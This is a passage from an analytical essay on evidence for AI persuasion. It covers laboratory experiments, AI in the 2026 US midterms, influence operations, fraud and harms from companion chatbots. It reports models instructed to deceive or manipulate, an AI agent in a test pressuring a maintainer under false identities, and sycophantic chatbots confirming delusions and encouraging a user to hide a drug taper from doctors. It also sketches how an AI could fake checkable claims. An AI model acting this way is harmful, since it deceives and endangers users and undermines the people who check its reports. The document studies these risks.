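Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. It corrected about four in ten of the answers that quiz takers would otherwise have got wrong, but when it argued for the wrong answer, it spoiled about two in ten of those they would have got right. This fits Sperber's idea that people compare a claim with what they already know. Doing so protects them less on subjects they know little about, which are often the ones they ask an AI about.

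Quiz takers also learned from experience. With each question, the share who followed Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who followed its right advice hardly changed. They took Claude's advice 61 percent of the time after an experience in which they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Similar experiences with human partners made no difference. Liu and colleagues treat this as an exploratory finding, but it is one of the clearest signs that people can learn to discount an unreliable AI. They can learn this only from an AI that lies about things they know, so a hostile system that told the truth until it told an important lie would give them no practice.

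Some of Claude's advantage over human persuaders may have come simply from its confident tone. It used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often than they did, and quiz takers tended to follow partners who used more of these words. An AI can easily sound confident about any answer, so ideally listeners would have ignored its tone. But the words may go along with other features of Claude's writing that persuaded people, so tone is only a possible explanation.

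### Manipulative tactics

People might recognise manipulative tactics even if they can't recognise false claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments on this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to persuade them to take one side using manipulative tactics, such as making them feel afraid or guilty. Others talked to Gemini with the same hidden goal, but its instructions didn't call for manipulation and barred it from deceiving them or inventing misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

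The table shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side had switched by the end.

| Subject | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30 percent of its replies when instructed to and in 9 percent when not. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often on policy and investments. The tactics clearly helped only on health supplements, where Gemini given only the goal did no better than the cards.

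In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, so these tactics may have backfired. Blaming an outside group and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the listener were both associated with more persuasion. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for testing many at once. Still, it is plausible that people guard against open pressure much more than against quiet doubts about others. The politician in the essay on misaligned AIs is in danger from such doubts, because the AI's goal is for him to distrust his adviser.

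Participants had little idea that Gemini was taking sides. In the policy and investment experiments, they gave average scores of 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The sceptical argument assumes that listeners know the AI may have other aims, and most of these people apparently didn't suspect it. They were better at judging competence. In the health experiments, where Gemini moved people least, they rated it as much less knowledgeable and more repetitive. (The cards were also unusually convincing in these experiments, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users.)

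Participants were less willing to spend money than to change their answers. At the end of each experiment, they could spend part of a small bonus in support of the view they now held. In the policy experiments, 15 percent of those who had talked to Gemini gave money to a campaign group, compared with 12 percent of those who had read the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. About 10 percent in every health group paid for a trial of their supplement. Spending was more common in the investment experiments, where about 60 percent of those who had talked to Gemini and 52 percent of card readers invested some of their bonus. They had a chance of doubling it, so they were acting in what they took to be their own interest, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interest.

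These defences may vary by country, since results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. Akbulut and colleagues also compared Gemini with one-sided cards, so the table understates Gemini's effect relative to giving people nothing.

### What listeners know about the speaker

Governments could require labels on all AI-written text, which might prompt people to discount it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read a policy message labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a person, or left unlabeled. The messages shifted participants' views by an average of 9.7 points, and the labels made no significant difference, although 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

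Some older studies found that people trust AI less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. But the survey also includes studies in which the label had little effect. Similarly, AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories reduce belief in them whether or not people realise they are talking to an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

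People can even be more open to a message when they think an AI wrote it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read messages against their own political views. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message and others that a person had, but the text was the same. Participants who thought it came from an AI were more receptive to it and more willing to share it and look for more information. They thought the AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

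Conversation adds another effect, because people can argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always took the opposite side, but some participants thought they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more. They thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change them.

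An AI's refusal to change its mind is a poor reason to agree with it. Arguing back is useful even if the other side never gives way, because the listener has to recall what she already knows and compare it with what she has just heard. If she doesn't argue because the AI won't budge, she loses one of the defences that Sperber describes. Tomaino used questions on which few people have strong views, so the effect may be smaller on subjects people care about.

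Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces its influence much more than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots shifted opinions by about 13 points, and that a notice saying the speaker was an AI made no difference. When people learned that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policy issues in the experiment. These people also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

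The theory predicts this difference. A listener can't infer a speaker's aim from the label "AI", and a person could lie to her just as an AI could. But once she knows that the chatbot is there to persuade her, she knows that it might have chosen the same arguments even if they were misleading. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate. In a second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants which side the AI would argue for. They concluded that a light warning of this kind helps.

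Listeners who were warned still shifted their views about half as far as those who weren't. Some of this shift may have been reasonable, since a persuader can make a good point. A warning also requires someone who knows the AI's purpose and is willing to disclose it. A campaign can disclose what it built a chatbot to do, but nobody could warn listeners about an aim that an AI system had acquired without its developers' knowledge.

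### Whether specific claims count as cheap talk

The premise that informed listeners give an interested speaker's claims no weight is false of real people. The sceptic can reply that many of these claims weren't cheap talk. Unlike "the program is safe", "independent laboratories found barium in air samples" is a claim a listener could look up, and the risk of being caught gives the speaker a reason to be careful. People seem to treat the two kinds of claim differently. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots were much less persuasive when they avoided facts. On this reading, people discount bare assertions but respond to specific claims because they take them for evidence.

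This reply defends the theory, but listeners can still be deceived. If the system writes that all 312 tests passed at 9.40 p.m., the engineer has evidence only if she opens the log or the chance that she might deters the system from lying. If the system can predict that she won't look, the sentence is as easy to fake as a plain assurance. People who believe a claim because it sounds checkable are relying on checks that may never have been made. That would explain why the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories worked about as well as its arguments against them, despite containing more falsehoods.

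These experiments can't show how much checking would help. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. The funds and supplements in the other experiments were invented too, so participants couldn't have looked them up.

Checking a few claims probably wouldn't help much. Suppose a listener picks five of the 40 claims in a typical conversation from the first conspiracy experiment and checks them perfectly. When the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, about 20 percent of its claims were clearly inaccurate, so she would find at least one of these 69 percent of the time. When it argued against the theory, about 10 percent were inaccurate, so she would still find one 43 percent of the time. If she had no idea at first which side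 was misleading her, finding a falsehood would make her only 62 percent confident that she was talking to the AI arguing for the conspiracy theory. Checking claims also wouldn't expose an AI that misled her using only true statements.

The engineer can test the conclusion directly by running the program on an isolated machine. Someone who wonders whether the government is hiding something has no such test, and must trust other people's investigations or remain unsure.

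To test the premise fully, researchers would have to tell people the AI's goal, let them check its claims, and give them something to lose if they were wrong. None of these experiments did all three. The quiz takers had money at stake, but they got only a vague warning and had no way to check the claims. The people who were told the chatbot's purpose were giving opinions on policy and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

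## Elections, influence campaigns and fraud outside the laboratory

Researchers pay people to talk to their chatbots, but a political campaign has to get voters' attention before it can persuade them. If AI persuaded people as well outside experiments as it does in them, campaigns and propagandists should be getting visible results by now, but there is little sign that they are. Criminals, who need to fool only a few people, seem to have had more success with AI.

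Figures about AI in politics can measure output (how much material someone produces), reach (how many real people pay attention to it) or effect (how far it changes what they believe or do). AI has made material very cheap to produce. Most published figures measure output, some measure reach, and hardly any measure effect.

### The American midterms of 2026

Tadepalli looks for an effect in the midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it in support of Republicans. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this was more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 cycle. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, voters would have swung towards the Republicans late in the campaign, and the polls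 would have missed part of that swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average across 27 races for governor and senator. Pew thought it far too early to say why. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models of who would turn out. If that is right, the miss is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

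The test is also too coarse to detect an effect the size of ordinary political advertising's, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Strength In Numbers puts the typical polling miss since 1998 at about 2.8 points in either direction, so AI advertisements could have worked as well as ordinary ones without a visible effect on the results. The October polls would also have already included anyone the advertisements had persuaded in September.

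A larger problem is that AI-generated advertisements are very different from the conversations in the experiments. A chatbot answers a person's objections with dozens of factual claims, while many of the midterm advertisements were short videos of events that never happened. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one from Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, that shows his opponent in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

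Strategists from both parties told NHPR that AI advertisements had not been pivotal or memorable, though this was their impression, not a measurement. A programmer in Dallas explained that when a campaign shows him an AI advertisement, he concludes that the campaign doesn't care about what it is making. He treats the lack of effort as a signal, much as an employer might treat an applicant's lack of schooling.

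The count of these advertisements may also omit the most convincing ones. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for visuals that looked AI-made, and it calls its count a minimum (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These methods would probably have missed a realistic advertisement with no disclaimer, or one with a script that an AI wrote for a human actor.

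### Getting voters to answer

AI text messaging is a closer match to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign gives a language model approved material and the model then holds thousands of text conversations a day. The difficulty is getting voters to reply. One campaign that Tadepalli cites heard back from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted, and only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. CBS News reports that another firm's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over 1 percent.

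A firm in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gave higher figures, saying that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm sells this service, so it has a reason to quote high numbers. Even so, by its figures only 0.5 to 2 percent of the people it texts have an extended conversation, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent by Tadepalli's.

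Telephone calls did no better two years earlier. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) describes calls by "Ashley", which introduced itself as an artificial intelligence volunteer for the candidate Matt Diemer. The company behind the calls said that fewer than one in ten people answer automated calls of any kind. Most people who answered Ashley's calls hung up within seconds.

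Simon concludes that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the purpose is good or bad. Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention, read long paragraphs and trust the AI by default, while a real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli also thinks that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but that seems less certain because many of them sign up for the money.

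AI can persuade well outside the laboratory when people are already listening. Linch describes a covert test by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The researchers' AI accounts did better than about 98 percent of real users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's tests, in which contractors rated written arguments. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Linch calls the study unethical but finds it more realistic because of the lying, since a hostile persuader would lie too.

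This is the best evidence that the laboratory effects also occur outside paid surveys. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, which removed what Simon and Tadepalli consider the main obstacle. Linch still places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, giving more weight to AI's small visible impact than to the experiments.

### What campaigns achieved before AI

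Weak results from AI campaigning are less surprising given how weak the effects of ordinary campaigning are. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. They did find effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. They also found effects when a campaign contacted people long before the election and measured the results immediately, but these faded before polling day.

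Campaigns are only slightly better at getting supporters to vote. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports a small benefit from text messages. An AI could therefore easily outperform a professional canvasser and still have almost no effect on a presidential race.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues studied whether AI would be cheaper than traditional campaigning. In two survey experiments with about 10,000 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. They then simulated a campaign, including the cost of getting voters to see the message or talk to the chatbot. Simon reports that the cost per persuaded voter came to between $48 and $75 with AI, against $100 with traditional methods.

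At those prices, a campaign with $1 million would persuade 10,000 people in the traditional way and somewhere between 13,000 and 21,000 with chatbots. This is a useful saving, but it assumes that the cost of recruiting each person stays the same as the campaign grows. It probably wouldn't, because the people most willing to chat with a campaign's bot would come first, and Chen and colleagues say that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale. The comparison also assumes that traditional campaigning persuades people at a steady price. If Kalla and Broockman are right, it may not persuade people in general elections at any price.

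The estimate may understate how persuasive newer models are, including those that beat expert humans in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If a better model doubled the number of people persuaded per conversation and recruitment cost the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about half. But a more persuasive model wouldn't make people more likely to open the message in the first place.

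### How many people an AI would have to reach

A simple sum shows why attention matters so much. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real campaign. Suppose a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, 40 percent of the shift lasts until the election, and the campaign has such a conversation with 2 percent of voters. The average opinion of the whole electorate then moves by

10 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.08 points.

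The table shows how the result changes with Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for the most persuasive chatbot, and with the much smaller effect from the American presidential experiment.

| Case | Shift among people reached (points) | Share that lasts | Voters reached | Change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40% | 2% | 0.08 |
| No fading | 10 | 100% | 2% | 0.20 |
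| Most persuasive chatbot | 15.9 | 40% | 2% | 0.13 |
| Half of voters reached | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Half reached, presidential race | 1.4 | 40% | 50% | 0.28 |

Reaching half the electorate instead of 2 percent would multiply the result by 25. Making the effect permanent would multiply it by only 2.5, and making the chatbot more persuasive would add about 60 percent. The effect would therefore matter only if the campaign reached a much larger audience, and 2 percent is already a generous assumption for a texting campaign.

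A small effect could still decide a very close election. Each chatbot in the Canadian experiment probably shifted intended votes by about 4 percentage points. With the same persistence and reach as in the starting case, that comes to 3 votes in every 10,000. In Florida in 2000, where about six million people voted, that would have been roughly 1,900 votes, and George W. Bush won the state by 537. American presidential preferences are harder to move than Canadian ones, so the true number would probably be smaller. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the chatbots had changed the result.

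### Voters who go to the chatbot

Campaigns struggle to draw voters into conversations, but many voters now start them with chatbots on their own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, use them to search for information. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a survey by a trade body for political consultants, in which at least 38 percent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary.

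This gives the owner of a popular chatbot, or anyone who can influence its answers, an audience that no texting campaign could get. Johnson's chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but neither he nor anyone else outside the company could check how it chose what to show him. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing views. The voter would then become more confident without learning much. This effect might not change who wins, and it would be hard to detect in a poll.

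Campaigns are already trying to shape these answers, sometimes harmlessly. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the race would be listed. Other attempts are deceptive. According to the Hindustan Times, a cybersecurity firm found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that posed as local newspapers to trick chatbots into covering certain candidates favourably. A reader who would distrust an unknown website might well believe the same claim in her usual chatbot's summary.

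Reaching more voters wouldn't be enough on its own, however. Suppose hidden arguments shift opinion by 1 point instead of 10, as Kalla's stealth experiment suggests. If they reach 38 percent of voters and 40 percent of the shift persists, average opinion moves by 0.15 points. That is only about twice the effect in the starting case, with an audience nineteen times as large. A chatbot that argued openly would have more effect on each user, but users and journalists would notice.

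### Propaganda with few readers

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most election campaigns, so Tadepalli treats their propaganda as a second test. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, covered five covert influence operations that had used its models. OpenAI graded them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

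Later reports describe more sophisticated operations. In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial service that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each persona should like, share or comment on real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term relationships rather than quick popularity. If so, the lack of viral posts is weak evidence that the operation failed. But an interaction can be as little as a fake persona liking a stranger's post, so the number of accounts reached doesn't show that the operation influenced anyone.

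A company also sees only what happens on its own systems. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Reports by AI developers therefore tend to cover operations caught using a well-monitored product. More careful operators may be using open models on their own machines.

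The clearest evidence on how AI affects propaganda output comes from a 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues of a site with links to Russia. When the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite news articles, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The study couldn't show how many people the site had persuaded outside the experiment.

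The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Readers who have seen such accounts will probably agree, but they are judging by the clumsy ones they noticed. Someone persuaded by a skilled fake account would remember it as an argument with an ordinary stranger.

### Fraud needs only a few victims

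Fraud can be profitable when it succeeds with only one person in ten thousand, a rate at which an election or influence campaign would fail. A swindler who sends a million messages at that rate and takes $5,000 from each victim takes in $500,000. Low reply rates matter even less to him if an AI model writes the replies.

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $890 million. That was about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion lost across all complaints. Unlike most figures on political AI, these measure harm to people and not just material produced, but they are still a poor measure of AI persuasion. Many victims won't have known an AI was involved, which makes the figures too low. In other cases, the AI may have supplied only a fake photograph or a cloned voice for a fraud that would have worked without it.

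Criminals use language models to converse with their victims. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested the first step of such frauds in 2024 by sending deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Emails that an AI had researched and written on its own got 54 percent of recipients to click a link, as did emails by human experts, while generic spam got 12 percent. The AI can write to far more people than the experts can, but getting someone to click a link is much easier than getting them to send money.

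The best-known case involved the engineering firm Arup. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office got a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and afterwards transferred about $25 million. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, so no AI argued with him or answered his doubts. He was right to doubt the first message, but he then treated several faces from a single source as independent confirmation. An AI agent tried a similar tactic in a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, using false identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer rejected it.

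### Why the evidence is missing

Tadepalli concludes from the lack of evidence for AI persuasion in politics that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over into the world. That may be true of the methods campaigns have tried, but the Reddit test makes it harder to believe that AI has no effect on anyone outside a survey. People can still be persuaded by an argument they aren't paid to read.

Limited use explains much of why AI persuasion has had little visible effect on elections so far. The trade body's survey found that 83 percent of political consultants regularly use AI, but voters don't see much of that work, such as analysing volunteers' notes or replacing campaign software. Campaigns seem to spend little on AI conversations compared with advertising. Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan paid $170,000 to a company that runs them, and CBS News quotes a description of the technique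 as "still very much in the experimental stage". If so, the midterms tested AI video much more thoroughly than AI persuasion. This explanation will get weaker with every election in which campaigns use chatbots heavily without visible effect.

Opposing campaigns might also cancel each other out. If both parties had equally good chatbots talking to the same voters, each could influence people without moving the average, and a party that stopped would give the other an advantage. Cancellation can't explain the advertising results by itself, because over 90 percent of the AI spending was on one side. Democrats may have answered with ordinary advertisements, but that would mean the AI ones weren't much more effective.

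The remaining possibility is that the effects are too small or too well hidden to detect, which is almost certainly true of some of them. Suppose people's opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. An experiment would need about 2.2 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.08 points in the whole electorate. No survey is that large, and election results are much too noisy to reveal such a small shift.

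Researchers could avoid this problem by waiting until a voter replies to a text, then randomly assigning her to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that discusses something unrelated. If the laboratory result holds and 4 points of the shift remain a month later, about 900 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, a campaign would need to text a little over 100,000 people to recruit that many, or several times more if most participants ignored the later survey. One firm sent 3 million texts in 2026, which is more than this trial would need.

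## Companions and trusted advisers

Most people in the persuasion experiments talked to a chatbot once, about a question the researchers had chosen. Someone who uses an assistant every day goes to it for help and intends to act on its advice. She has months of past answers to judge it by, but she may have stopped checking them.

It can be sensible to stop checking. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes, and a mistake she fails to catch loses her five hours on average. Checking then saves time only if the assistant is wrong more than once in thirty answers. If it is wrong once in a hundred, she saves time on average by taking its word. But a single mistake may do far more damage than the average one. She also stops learning how reliable the assistant is. After five hundred unchecked answers, "it has never let me down" means only that she hasn't noticed a mistake. An adviser whom nobody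 checks can therefore keep a good reputation without telling the truth, unlike Sobel's hostile adviser, who has to tell the truth to earn trust.

### Cases and lawsuits

The worst known outcomes involve people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Torres survived, but press reports link similar cases to at least 14 deaths. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

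The case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy, involved something closer to ordinary advice. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she had begun to worry that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that it drew up a schedule for stopping the drug within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model she used is no longer available. No court has ruled on the allegations.

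The New York Times found that Wan expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, but she took her doubts to the adviser that had given her the plan, and in some exchanges it reassured her.

Other families allege something closer to steering. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that over three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism, and that this contributed to his suicide. A chatbot that only built on each of his questions might also have reached nihilism, so the direction of the conversation doesn't show that ChatGPT had an aim.

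Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight American states have sued over harm to ChatGPT users. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and OpenAI disputes the cause in at least one case. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. These cases give good reason to think that long use of a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or what would have happened to the same people without it.

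Complete chat logs show more than the extracts in a lawsuit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In 21 percent of their messages, the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

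Moore and colleagues recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so the flattery in these conversations may have been ordinary. Conversations tended to continue much longer after romantic messages, but the researchers can't say whether the romance kept people talking or whether people who talk a lot are more likely to bring it up.

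### What the companies can count

Only the developers can see how common such conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and that the same share seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million seemed unusually attached.

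OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the estimates. More importantly, the estimates don't show whether ChatGPT causes these problems. About a tenth of humanity used ChatGPT every week, and many of those people would have had psychosis or mania anyway. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot to find out whether it adds to the number. The attachment figure is more informative about cause, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it.

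Anthropic looked for influence more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort what the user believed, and whether the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

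| What the conversation could do | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Replace the user's moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Replace the user's decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A severe rating for beliefs means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The ratings measure potential harm, and the method is rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100. They regard this as a lower bound because they saw each conversation in isolation, and few people come back to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

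Claude rarely pressured users. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. A programmer soon finds out if the code doesn't run, but someone who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may never learn whether Claude's answer was right.

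Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations rated moderate or severe. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret, but it stayed above average among those who had adopted a false belief, so a user's approval is not evidence that the advice was true.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, such exchanges became more common among the conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

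Both companies have trouble spotting harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time. OpenAI says recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### Experiments that last for weeks

Random assignment can separate the effects of using a companion chatbot from the problems that lead people to seek one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use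 it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that one measure of dependence rose by about 18 percent in each of two groups, but the pattern is less convincing because the measure was distress at going without AI in one group and failure to cut down in the other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

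Companions probably help some people and make others more dependent, but three or four weeks is a short time to form a relationship. These results also don't show whether a companion can persuade its user of anything. Someone may be miserable without her chatbot and still ignore its opinion on whom to vote for. Kalla's eight-week experiment comes closest to testing this, and its small effects are evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people easy to persuade, at least on politics, where they hear many other views.

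### Agreement without an aim

Flattery can produce extreme beliefs even if the system has no opinion of its own. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, usually the one she finds more likely, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence that favours one side by three to two. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she stated.

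If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each supporting reply multiplies her odds by 1.5. Twelve more supporting replies than opposing ones make her 99 percent sure, because 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. When the chatbot flattered in every reply, half of the simulated users became this sure of the false claim. Even when it flattered in only one reply in ten, this outcome was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put the real rate of sycophancy at 50 to 70 percent in a range of leading models.

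Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but didn't prevent it. In each round of the simulation, the chatbot chooses between two true facts, each with a 40 percent chance of supporting the false claim. At least one supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a flattering chatbot can usually find one to mention.

Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but didn't solve the problem. But the paper's title makes ideal reasoners sound more vulnerable than they are. Someone who reasons perfectly from correct beliefs about the chatbot will be right at least 99 times in 100 when she is 99 percent sure. Most of the danger comes from mistaking a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source. Real people may also suspect the flattery and carry on anyway, as Torres did.

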